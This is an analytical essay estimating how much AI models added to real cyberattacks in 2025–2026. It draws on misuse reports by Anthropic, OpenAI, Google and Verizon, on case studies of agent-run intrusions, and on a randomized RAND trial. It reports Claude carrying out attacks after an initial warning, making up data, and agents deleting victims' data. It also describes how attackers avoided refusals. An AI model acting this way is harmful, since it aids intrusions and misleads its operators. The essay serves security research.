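An account can get a much higher score than another even if its user got far less uplift. Suppose a skilled intruder who is already inside a hospital's network asks Claude to tidy up a script. The account might get 33 points for threat, 15 for vulnerability and 27 for impact, or 75 in total, although the intruder could have managed without Claude. The account of a beginner who gets working malware that they could never have written, but hasn't used it yet, might get 12, 32 and 6, or 50 in total.

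Guru and colleagues warn that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful". But they also treat high scores as a sign of which attackers "get the most uplift from AI", a stronger claim than the scores support. They report that accounts using Claude for lateral movement averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. But they say lateral movement has one of the highest risk weights in their scoring, so the weighting may explain part of this gap.

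Claude graded the attackers' technical skill, based on their prompts and use of tools. Skill is hard to judge from a conversation, because a beginner can paste in code from another chatbot and an expert can type short, lazy requests. As a check, the researchers removed the skill grade from the score. The top six accounts stayed in the same order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (the correlation between the two rankings was 0.96).

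So errors in Claude's grades would have little effect on the ranking. They could have more effect on another conclusion of the study, that AI lets unskilled people do what once took an expert. Anthropic supports this with the finding that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. If Claude often put attackers in the wrong group, the two groups would look more alike than they are.

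Even if every grade were correct, the comparison would lack a baseline from before AI. Guru and colleagues write that using 16 techniques might have indicated a well-resourced operation five years ago, but they give no data from that time. Metasploit already offered beginners many ready-made exploits by then. Asking a model about 16 techniques is also much easier than using them against a real company.

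### Why did the risk scores rise?

In the study, the share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5 percent in the first six months to 56.1 percent in the next six. Nearly all of these accounts were medium risk. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) used an earlier version of the data, with 793 accounts, of which fewer than 1 percent were high or critical risk.

It doesn't take a large change in behavior to move that many accounts from low to medium. If the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would be enough. Part of such an increase could come from more attackers switching to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because using a coding agent adds points to the score even if the attackers' requests stay the same. Over the whole year, 80 percent of the accounts misused Claude Code.

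Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 1,000 medium-risk attackers use Claude in each half of the year. In the first half, Anthropic catches 200 of the low-risk ones and 100 of the medium-risk ones, so a third of the banned accounts are medium-risk. In the second half, it gets better at spotting medium-risk attackers and catches 255 of them, along with 200 low-risk ones. The medium-risk share rises to 56 percent, although the attackers haven't changed.

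The researchers point out that the requests also changed, with more people asking for help with activity inside networks. This is some evidence of a real shift, but better detection of such activity would produce the same change in the records. Anthropic has since used the study's findings to improve its detection of high-risk accounts, so a similar study next year could find more of them for that reason alone.

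The study has no comparison group of attackers without AI. They may also have done more work inside networks in late 2025, because of a new tool or a fall in the price of stolen logins. Anthropic might learn more by comparing attackers it banned within days with similar ones who kept their access for months. If the police or a security company could identify the victims, and the attackers with longer access had many more, that would be reasonable evidence of uplift. The comparison would still miss some of the effect of AI in general, since a banned attacker can switch to another model.

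### Verizon's test of old and new techniques

Verizon's analysts compared Anthropic's records with MITRE's list of known malware and hacking tools, which includes the techniques each program performs. For each technique that an attacker had sought Claude's help with, they counted how many programs on the list already performed it. They judged a technique to be rarer if fewer programs performed it. This is one of the few studies of real attackers with an explicit baseline, in this case existing software.

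Across 9,897 observations, the median number of known programs for the technique involved was 55. Under 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none. The most common techniques included disguising files and deleting traces of an intrusion. Rare techniques included planting malware in the software that runs before a computer's operating system loads.

Verizon concluded from this result that "AI's primary impact is currently operational", meaning it mainly speeds up familiar techniques. The analysts added that companies didn't need to reinvent their defenses, but warned that this assessment "might be obsolete by the time this report is finally published". The data ended in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos.

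The test is good evidence that these attackers mostly asked for help with old techniques. It is much weaker evidence about what they could have done without Claude, because a particular criminal might not have been able to get or use the programs on MITRE's list. Some of them belong to intelligence services that don't sell them.

The count also stays the same however much AI speeds up the work. Suppose an attacker needs a week to adapt an existing tool so that antivirus software no longer recognizes it, and Claude cuts this to an hour. If the attacker uses the time saved to break into ten companies instead of one, most of the harm is due to AI, but the count for the technique is still 55 programs. Verizon itself says that AI is "lowering the barrier" for less sophisticated attackers, which may well be true, but the test can't show it.

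ATT&CK's categories are also broad. An exploit for a previously unknown flaw falls under the same technique as an exploit that has been public for ten years, so an AI model could discover hundreds of new flaws without any rare techniques appearing in the results. The catalog also has no entry for an AI agent that links many steps together and decides what to do next. The state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025 got the maximum risk score of 100, though it used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used.

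A median of 55 is hard to interpret without the same figure for attackers who don't use AI. Common techniques by definition appear in a lot of malware, so almost any group of attackers would have a high median. If the median without AI were 80, a median of 55 would suggest that AI was leading attackers to rarer techniques, whereas if it were 30, AI users would be using more common techniques than other attackers. Verizon could estimate the median without AI by applying its test to intrusions from before ChatGPT.

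Verizon also made a comparison with its own breach records. Phishing made up 44 percent of the techniques for getting into a network that attackers sought Claude's help with, and exploiting software flaws made up 32 percent. Yet phishing's share of real breaches had barely changed in several years. Verizon's analysts suggest that AI may not be making phishing of organizations more successful, even if it improves an attacker's English. However, phishing's share would also stay the same if phishing breaches and all other breaches both doubled. Verizon's breach records also exclude fraud against individuals, where it thinks AI could have had more effect.

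### Do OpenAI and Google see new capabilities?

OpenAI and Google publish periodic reports on misuse that comment on whether AI has given attackers something new. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) found no evidence that the company's models had given attackers new tactics or offensive capabilities. Attackers had instead added AI to their existing methods. For example, a scam network apparently based in Cambodia had tried to use it to work more efficiently and make fewer mistakes.

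OpenAI's reports from 2026 give little reason to change this judgment, because they are mostly about other kinds of misuse. The case studies in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) cover scams and covert influence operations, but not malware. In the accompanying announcement, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI writes that attackers typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. Its June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that used ChatGPT for propaganda about American technology policy.

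An October 2026 report covered Russian and Iranian propaganda. Russian operatives had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake research organization in Latin America, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026). But much of what the organization published appeared to be original research by local employees, who seem not to have known they were working for Russians. Counting the whole operation as AI-enabled would credit AI with the employees' work too.

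Google has changed its assessment much more. The Google Threat Intelligence Group, which produces its reports, can see malware in use as well as requests to Google's model, Gemini, because it also investigates break-ins at companies through Google's subsidiary Mandiant. In November 2025, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that, since the company's previous analysis in January, attackers had gone beyond using AI "just for productivity gains" and had begun to deploy "novel AI-enabled malware", including programs that changed their behavior while running.

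Three months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) again described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Google had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape", according to Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google*. These statements are consistent, because malware that uses a model to rewrite its code has a new design but may be no harder to catch than Emotet, whose code already changed each time it ran.

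In May 2026, Google reported the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale against a popular tool for managing computer systems. The exploit bypassed the second step of a two-step login but still required a valid username and password. Google told the maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began.

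Google's evidence that AI was involved is fairly good. The script contained textbook-style explanations and a made-up severity score, both typical of a language model. But this mainly shows that a model wrote the script, and a person might have found the flaw first. Google argues that AI also helped find the flaw because it was a mistake in the program's logic, which language models are good at spotting and traditional scanners tend to miss. Human experts can also find such mistakes, so how much AI added depends on whether these criminals had that skill or could have hired someone who did.

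The same report has a better example of how AI might add scale. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. Google says this produced a collection of exploits that "would be impractical to manage without AI assistance". These reports rarely include such an explicit claim about what a group could have done without AI. The claim is plausible, since reading and fixing exploit code is slow, but Google doesn't say how large the collection was or how many people it would have taken to build it by hand.

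Google also examined PROMPTSPY, malware for Android phones that sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen and gets back instructions on where to tap or swipe. A fixed script could tap or swipe in the right place only if its author knew the layout in advance, so AI probably improves on older automation here. Google found that propagandists used AI to write articles and create images but had gained no breakthrough capabilities from it.

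Google's language became stronger in the autumn. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) and *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered Google's September report, and the latter describes agents automating stages of an attack with less human direction. The next edition, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (November 16), describes attackers moving "beyond basic prompting" to autonomous multi-agent systems. A companion post, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (Google, 2026), uses the shift to promote a Google security product.

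Google's assessment in January 2025 was that AI made attackers' work faster, and by November 2026 it was describing autonomous operations. OpenAI's October 2025 judgment is hard to compare with this, partly because it is over a year old and partly because the companies set different standards. OpenAI asked whether its models had given attackers any new offensive capability, while Google, in its February report, asked whether anything had fundamentally altered the threat landscape. A single zero-day exploit that criminals could not have developed without AI would meet OpenAI's standard but probably not Google's.

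Both standards can also miss a large effect, such as many more people carrying out ordinary ransomware attacks. An autonomous attack isn't necessarily new or more harmful, since Mirai also spread with nobody directing it. But an AI agent can adapt to an unfamiliar network, which Mirai could not do, so it is more useful to compare the agent with a person using Metasploit on a similar network, by how long each takes, how much each costs and how often each succeeds.

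## What did AI add in the best-known attacks?

The best-documented accounts of real attacks contain enough detail to separate, at least roughly, what existing tools did, what the AI did and what people still had to do. But published accounts don't compare an AI agent with a person using Metasploit on a similar network, so estimating what the AI added also takes judgment about what a competent team with ordinary tools would have achieved against the same victims.

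### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged that the Chinese state sponsored it. Nearly everything the public knows about the campaign comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025).

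The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A person began each attack by entering a target. Software the group had built then split the attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried stolen passwords on other machines and sorted the data they found by intelligence value.

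People still approved the main decisions: moving from searching a network to attacking it, using stolen passwords to go deeper, and the final choice of data to take. These approvals were quick. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude spent two to six hours taking data from a database, and the operator spent five to 20 minutes.

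Anthropic estimated from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. It gives no formula, and the share depends a lot on how the work is measured. People did only about 3 to 5 percent of the work by time, if the shortest human time in each example is paired with Claude's shortest time, and the longest with the longest. They made almost none of the requests, since Claude made thousands, but they made all the decisions to escalate an attack.

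Doing a large share of the work also doesn't imply a large uplift. When a criminal scans the internet with ZMap, the software sends every probe, but that is not a major advance in 2026. If people did 10 to 20 percent of the work in this campaign, the same staff could in principle have handled five to ten times as many targets as they could by hand. That is the upper limit on Claude's uplift, because without it they would have used scripts and scanners for part of the rest.

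Claude's mistakes further limited how much it could add. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. Some of the passwords it reported didn't work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were public information. The operators therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic calls an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful intrusions. If that means three to five, the group got into 10 to 17 percent of its targets. That rate is hard to judge because nobody has published the success rate of similar groups against similar targets.

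### Was GTG-1002 anything new?

Some security researchers objected that outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's account. The company named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that security companies often release to help others search their own networks. It did notify affected organizations and share information with the authorities and industry partners, so some outsiders have seen more than the public has. Still, the 80 to 90 percent figure is based entirely on Anthropic's interpretation of its own records.

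The skeptics also noted that, by Anthropic's own account, the group relied "overwhelmingly" on open-source security-testing tools, such as network scanners, password crackers and programs for attacking databases. Anyone could download these, and scripts could already run many of them in sequence. Anthropic also had something to gain from a dramatic story, since it ended its report by urging security teams to use AI for defense.

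Anthropic doesn't dispute that the tools were ordinary, but says the group's own development work went into "integration rather than novel capabilities". Claude read each tool's output and chose the next command, which people mostly had to do themselves with older tools. It did this for several targets at once and kept track of each attack over several days. Inside one victim's network, without detailed instructions, it found the internal services, mapped how they connected and picked out the valuable databases.

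Anthropic seems to be right that a system that chooses the next step reasonably well is more than a new way to run old programs. The skeptics have a stronger case about the results. State hackers had broken into technology companies and governments for decades, and a competent team with the same open-source tools would probably have breached a similarly small number of targets.

Without AI, the team would have needed more staff or more time. Suppose a skilled person needs two weeks to attack one target with ordinary tools. Thirty targets would take 60 person-weeks, compared with 6 to 12 if people do only 10 to 20 percent of the work. An intelligence service with 60 person-weeks to spare could have attacked all thirty anyway, so AI would have saved it money but added no victims. One with only 12 would have had to drop most of its targets without AI. Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced,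 which makes the first case somewhat more likely.

Anthropic also concludes that less experienced groups can now "potentially" carry out attacks on this scale. GTG-1002 is poor evidence for that, because professionals built the software that directed Claude, and they checked its output. Attacks by less skilled people are a better test.

### Six hundred firewalls

Between January 11 and February 18, 2026, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in 55 countries. Firewalls control which traffic passes between an organization's network and the internet. Amazon's security team investigated the campaign and found that the attacker had used commercial AI services.

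According to The Hacker News (2026), the attacker got in through administrator login pages that the firewalls' owners had left open to the internet, with weak passwords and no second login step. The attacker didn't exploit any flaw in the firewalls themselves. CJ Moses, the Amazon security chief who reported the findings, called these "fundamental security gaps that AI helped an unsophisticated actor exploit at scale".

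Scanning for login pages and guessing weak passwords were among the first parts of an attack to be automated. Mirai captured tens of thousands of devices in a day that way. This campaign took about 39 days to get into 600 firewalls, or roughly 15 a day. The two totals aren't directly comparable, because a firewall is much more valuable to an attacker than a home camera. But a competent team with a scanner and a password-guessing program could surely have got into at least as many firewalls without AI.

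Amazon's claim is about a less competent attacker. CRN's *AI Let ‘Unsophisticated’ Hacker Breach 600 Fortinet Firewalls, AWS Says* quotes Moses as saying that AI is "lowering the barrier to entry" and lets such people work at greater scale. Testing this requires knowing what this attacker could have done with free tools and without AI. If they could have followed a tutorial and broken into 500 devices, the uplift is 100 devices and the attributable fraction is one sixth. If they would have given up, AI accounts for all 600. The attacker's record before using AI would help narrow this range, but Amazon's description of their limited skill doesn't settle it.

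The number of devices also measures only how often the attacker got past a login page. One organization can own several firewalls, and getting into one is an early step in theft or extortion. An attacker who can guess passwords at scale may still fail at the harder steps that follow.

A case from June 2026 may be better evidence that AI can supply missing skill. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a beginner who breached 14 companies by having AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI do the hands-on work. The beginner still showed their inexperience by leaving serious flaws in their own work. Fourteen companies is far fewer than 600 firewalls, but breaching a company from vague instructions requires more of the AI than trying weak passwords does.

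### Nine Mexican government agencies

In February 2026, the Israeli security startup Gambit Security reported a more damaging attack. An unknown person had used Claude to find flaws in Mexican government networks, write scripts to exploit them and work out how to automate data theft, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). Gambit published its full technical report that April, after giving the affected agencies time to respond.

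Gambit's early findings put the activity at about a month from December, but the full report dated it from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says* adds that the attacker also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and that the two companies' models helped search the networks, run commands, develop exploits and analyze data.

Claude at first warned the attacker about apparent malicious intent but later complied and ran thousands of commands on government networks, according to a news report quoted in Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. According to Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026), the attacker combined manual techniques with AI-assisted automation, which greatly reduced the time the intrusions took.

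Gambit put the theft at 195 million citizen records and 150 gigabytes of data. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total must include more than one record for many people. According to the security company SOCRadar, Monterrey's water utility lost about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 records of vendors' bids, while the stolen data as a whole included tax records, health information and details about victims of domestic violence. A count of nine agencies gives the water utility the same weight as an agency that holds data on millions of people.

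Mexican authorities denied the breach. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes the denial but still records the event as an actual harm, based on Gambit's report and expert analysis. Anthropic investigated, disrupted the activity and banned the accounts involved, which gives Gambit's account some support. Anthropic's response is good evidence that someone used Claude for an attack, but it doesn't confirm how many records they took.

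Thefts on this scale from the Mexican government didn't require AI. In September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, the hacktivist group Guacamaya released material from a theft of about six terabytes of defense ministry data. That is about 40 times as much as Gambit reported, though the amount of data is a poor measure of harm, since leaking a short list of vulnerable people can do more damage than leaking a huge archive of routine emails.

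The more interesting difference is the number of people involved. Gambit believes that one person broke into nine organizations in under two months. A competent team could probably have done the same with ordinary tools, but one person would have had to choose and type many commands and read the results. AI probably made the campaign much faster, and without it some of the nine organizations might have escaped.

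### Online retailers in the autumn of 2026

The strongest evidence of uplift from real attacks so far comes from campaigns against online shops. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) reconstructs one of these campaigns from a server the attacker used to stage the attacks. Sela directs threat intelligence at Gambit, the company that investigated the Mexican case.

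The attacker used three open-source programs that turn language models into agents. Strix looked for flaws, Cairn carried out break-ins, and Hermes coordinated the work and took instructions. They ran on a mix of models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and the downloadable GLM-5.2. Between September 10 and 15, the attacker launched 105 attack projects and compromised at least 27 companies to varying degrees. If each project had a different target, about a quarter succeeded.

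The attacker stole at least 600,000 unexpired credit card records from two companies and put card-stealing scripts on five companies' websites. The agents also got some access to a major US airline and a Fortune 500 hotel and leisure company, among others. Some of the agents' instructions were to delete traces of the attack, and in at least one case this cleanup destroyed the victim's data.

Unlike a kit, which follows the same path each time, these agents mostly took different paths. In one break-in, they used a flaw in a login form to get into the site's administration pages, took control of the server and then went on to the company's blog on another machine. They chose each step after seeing the result of the last. A human expert could have done the same, but older automation could not have done it on dozens of unfamiliar sites.

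The attacker did a small but useful part of the work. They typed 1,951 prompts in 260 sessions with Hermes, or about 7.5 per session. Most were short orders to start an attack or look further into something, but others showed some technical knowledge. In one, the attacker asked whether a file upload feature could be used to run code. In another, they pointed out that the agent had put a tag in the wrong place on a web page. The attacker probably understood websites and could have attacked a few of them without AI.

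The evidence is better than in most such cases. Sela found stolen data on the server and confirmed that some of the card-stealing scripts were, or had been, on the victims' sites. For other break-ins, he relied on logs of the attack and the agents' own reports. Such reports can be exaggerated, as GTG-1002's operators discovered, but the ones Sela could check were accurate. He warns that this interim account may contain a few errors.

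Sela's report also led to the discovery of other attackers. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched for Cairn control panels that their owners had left open to the internet. His *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026) describes more than 20 panels that were probably malicious. Fourteen of them, with over 1,100 attack projects, seemed to belong to one Chinese-speaking group that was trying to break into online shops and payment systems.

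Reuters reviewed the busiest attacker's activity and independently identified the victims. It reported in *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (Claims Journal, 2026) that the attacker's agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites since September 25 and had breached sites belonging to over 100 companies. The attacker's instructions on how to break in were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. A successful break-in usually took the agents about 23 hours.

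Several victims confirmed incidents but described them as minor. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the attacker had reached only a separate site with product support information. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the attacker had taken in total, so the number of breached companies is much more certain than the amount of harm.

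This may be the same attacker that Sela investigated, since both used Cairn against online shops and gave instructions in Chinese. Adding the 27 companies to the 100 could therefore count some of them twice.

### What did a break-in cost?

The low prices in headlines about these campaigns measure different things. Sela's $25 is the average cost of a completed scan, whether or not it led to a break-in. If a quarter of the targets were breached, that would come to about $100 per company breached. Fagerland's estimate is about $5,000 for the whole campaign, which is $50 per successful break-in or about $4 per site attempted. None of these figures includes the attackers' own time.

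Human labor would have cost far more than the AI agents. Strix ran for 633 hours in late August, checking 138 machines. Its 146 scans would have cost about $3,700 at the average Sela found. A person working the same number of hours at $50 an hour would have cost almost $32,000. This comparison is rough, because an expert might have worked faster than the agents or skipped hopeless targets, but the difference is large enough to allow for considerable error.

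Low costs can increase the number of victims as well as profits. Suppose that access to a small shop is worth $1,000 to a criminal and that 8 percent of attempts succeed, about the rate in Fagerland's case. An attempt is then worth $80 on average. A skilled person who spends a day on each site and values the day at $200 would lose money, so they would have no reason to attack the shop. With an agent that costs $4 or even $25 per attempt, the attack would be profitable on average. Without AI, shops like this may well not be attacked at all.

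Fixed automation could also attack shops in bulk if they shared a weakness. Over one weekend in September 2020, criminals put card-stealing code on almost 2,000 shops that used an outdated version of the Magento shopping software, far more than the agents managed in several weeks. AI's advantage is therefore probably greater when attackers have to attack each site differently than when thousands of sites run the same vulnerable program.

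A November campaign against payment companies shows why the amount stolen is a poor guide to how much AI added. According to ThreatRoundup's *AI Agents Stole 737,793 Cards From Payment Processors for $3 a Target* (2026), an attacker pointed Strix at 26 payment and affiliate companies and took data on 737,793 cards from three of them. That is more than the 600,000 cards in Sela's case, but only 400,250 were unexpired and 184,965 came with security codes. SOCRadar, which investigated, had not seen the data for sale.

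ThreatRoundup describes the method of entry as "nothing exotic", and it included exploiting a publicly known flaw. A competent criminal with a scanner and an existing exploit could probably have broken into some of the same companies. SOCRadar was also only moderately confident that Cairn's agents had extracted the card data. The attack was serious, but the retail campaigns are better evidence that AI did something a kit could not have.

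### Flaws that nobody knew about

An exploit for a previously unknown flaw is perhaps the best candidate for something AI adds beyond older automation, because a ready-made attack kit can't include an exploit that doesn't exist yet. The best-known example is the zero-day exploit that Google reported in May 2026, but it has no confirmed victims, and Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reported that the attempt had been thwarted.

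The case shows that criminals could probably get a working exploit with AI's help, so AI could have added a lot. No one is known to have been harmed by AI in this case. IANS's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) interprets the case as a sign that AI is speeding up the usual work of finding flaws and writing exploits, rather than creating new kinds of attack. That is reasonable, but a faster search can still matter a great deal if criminals would otherwise have found nothing.

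In the retail campaigns, AI agents also found and exploited less famous flaws. Many were probably mistakes in one company's own website, so no seller would have had a ready-made exploit for them. In one case that Fagerland described to Reuters, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application. They then searched records for related systems, found a control panel and spent hours working out how to make its server run their commands. Fagerland, who has worked in security for nearly three decades, said it was not "script kiddie stuff", meaning the work of unskilled attackers who rely on other people's tools.

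Ordinary scanners are weak at combining several small security mistakes into a working attack. Without AI, an attacker would probably have needed to be an expert or hire one for break-ins that depended on such combinations.

In November, Google described a system, which it named exploit_agent, that Russian-speaking hackers had built to watch for security updates to widely used software. The system worked out what flaw each update fixed, wrote an exploit for it and used the exploit without waiting for a person. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that data on the hackers' server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets.

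These flaws were already known, because the software's makers had published patches for them (Faisal, 2026, *Google Says AI Agents Now Turn Patches Into Working Exploits*). Human experts have long studied patches in the same way, and the NCSC found in 2023 that working exploits usually appeared within a week. AI probably speeds up this work and lets one group watch more programs.

Speed alone may add less than it seems to. Verizon reported a median of 43 days for a complete fix. If half of vulnerable sites install a patch within that time, and a constant proportion of the remaining sites do so each day, 98 percent would still be vulnerable after one day and 89 percent after seven. An exploit that arrives after one day instead of seven would reach only about 10 percent more sites. The gain could be much larger against organizations that patch within days, or against obscure software that no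 human would have bothered to study.

Many of the exploits may not work either. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Most did nothing, and AI had probably written them. Counting AI-written exploits would therefore greatly overstate what attackers gained.

Google also counted 22 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. The increase is consistent with AI helping attackers find flaws, but the count doesn't separate flaws that AI found from those that people found. It could also have risen because defenders got better at noticing such attacks.

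Google called the exploit_agent operation the first to run without a person at any stage. A year earlier, Anthropic had called GTG-1002 the first documented attack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". Both can be right, because GTG-1002's operators approved each important step. But human involvement is a poor measure of what AI adds, since the Mirai malware spread without human involvement and without AI.

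### What the models could do elsewhere

None of these attacks shows what the most capable models could add. AISI's results for Claude Mythos show what a model can do when researchers give it the task. The attackers in the retail campaigns used weaker models, some of which anyone can download, and still got into dozens of companies.

AI companies' own agents have also broken into real systems. Otto mentions an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, in the summer of 2026. No criminal had sent it, and it didn't appear to have particular targets. The incident is strong evidence that an agent can break into a real company's systems, but it doesn't show that criminals had access to an equally capable agent or would have used it the same way.

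### The four cases compared

The last row of this table is a judgment about a competent team with the same targets and ordinary tools. Without AI, the actual attackers in the firewall case would probably have done worse than such a team, so the row may understate how much AI added for them.

| | GTG-1002 | Firewalls | Mexican government | Online retailers (Sela) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Existing tools** | Open-source scanners, password crackers and database tools | Scripts could already scan for logins and guess passwords | Little public detail | Card-stealing scripts of a familiar kind |
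| **AI's part** | An estimated 80–90% of tactical work, including many choices of the next step | Helped an unskilled attacker work at scale | Exploits, thousands of commands and data analysis | Most of the attack, with different paths for different victims |
| **People's part** | Chose targets and approved the main steps | One person or a small group ran the campaign | Gave instructions and did some hacking by hand | Chose goals and typed 1,951 short prompts |
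| **Breached** | "A handful" of about 30 targets | Over 600 devices | Nine agencies, though authorities denied it | At least 27 companies in six days |
| **Evidence from** | Anthropic alone | Amazon | Gambit, with some support from Anthropic | Gambit, using the attacker's server and victims' websites |
| **A competent team without AI** | Probably a similar number of breaches, with more staff or time | Probably at least as many devices | Probably similar thefts, with more people or time | Some of the same breaches, but probably far fewer for the same money |

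## Do people attack better with AI in controlled trials?

Nobody reran the firewall or retail campaigns without AI, so estimates of what a competent team would have managed with ordinary tools are informed guesses. In a laboratory, researchers can get a better estimate by randomly choosing which participants get AI and giving everyone the same systems to attack. With enough participants, the two groups should be similar in skill, patience, motivation and other traits, including ones nobody measured. The success rate of the group without AI is then a fair estimate of how the other group would have done without it.

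In hacking contests, teams that choose to use AI may already be better than those that don't, which makes it hard to tell how much the AI helped. According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, AI agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams in a 2026 contest run by the training company Hack The Box. The agents may not be the reason those teams ranked so high, because the company's chief executive said AI was turning up most often alongside some of the strongest practitioners, who would presumably have done well anyway.

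In another of the company's contests, 120 teams used AI agents and 958 didn't. SecurityBrief US's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports large gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less-skilled ones. The agents may have hindered beginners, or the beginners who were struggling most may have been the keenest to try one.

A trial can't isolate the effect of AI if everyone works without it first and with it second. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) used this order. Novices completed 32 phases of an attack without a language model and 39 with one, a gain of 22 percent, while experts completed 6 percent fewer with the model. The novices may have improved through practice, and the experts may have got tired or bored by the second stage. Neither difference was statistically significant, and Meta's researchers concluded that they couldn't attribute the result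 to the model.

### The RAND trial

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on a randomized trial that AISI commissioned RAND to run. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges. Some were novices, and others had technical backgrounds, including some experience in cybersecurity. Half of the participants could use AI.

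The challenges covered networks, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. They formed three "attack chains", each a series of linked tasks that made up a complete attack. Participants had eight hours and used the AI as a chatbot, asking it questions and carrying out the attack themselves. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

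RAND's summary describes the control group only as "without AI access", so its members could have had anything from a search engine to a computer full of hacking tools. The same gain would be stronger evidence that AI adds something beyond older automation if the control group had hacking tools.

On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Among participants who finished a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. Hardly anyone finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The gains in completing whole chains were generally not statistically significant, nor were the speed-ups.

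AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, because the AI seems to have given people some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going, rather than improving their work at every stage. The effect on motivation is hard to interpret because participants knew which group they were in. People who joined a study of AI but weren't given access to it might have given up sooner, which would make the AI look more useful than it was.

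Refusals had the opposite effect. Half of the people with AI had a model refuse to answer, and 40 percent of those needed three or more follow-ups. About a fifth of the AI group, or some 16 people, therefore lost time to the models' safeguards. The trial thus measured uplift from chatbots as companies offered them. A criminal could avoid the refusals by using a downloadable model with its safeguards removed, though that model might be weaker.

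### Why "not significant" doesn't mean "no uplift"

A result is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large. In a small trial, chance can produce large differences, so a useful tool may not show a statistically significant benefit.

RAND's summary gives no confidence intervals, the ranges of true gains that fit the data reasonably well, but the size of the trial allows a rough estimate. Suppose that half of the participants were novices, so that about 39 novices had AI and 39 didn't. Suppose also that 30 percent of those without AI finished the easiest chain. An 18-point gain would then mean about 19 finishers instead of 12, so the whole result would depend on seven people. With p1 and p0 as the success rates with and without AI, and n as the number of people in each group:

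- Standard error = √[(p1(1 − p1) + p0(1 − p0)) / n] = √[(0.48 × 0.52 + 0.30 × 0.70) / 39] ≈ 0.109, or 10.9 points.
- 95 percent interval = 18 ± 1.96 × 10.9, or about −3 to +39 points.

This interval includes zero, so the result isn't significant. It also includes a gain of 39 points, which would more than double the novices' success rate. If the technical participants' rate rose from 50 to 55 percent, their interval would run from about −17 to +27 points. The difference between the two gains is 13 points, give or take 31, so the trial would be far too small to show that novices benefited more. (These are illustrations, and a success rate nearer zero would narrow the intervals.)

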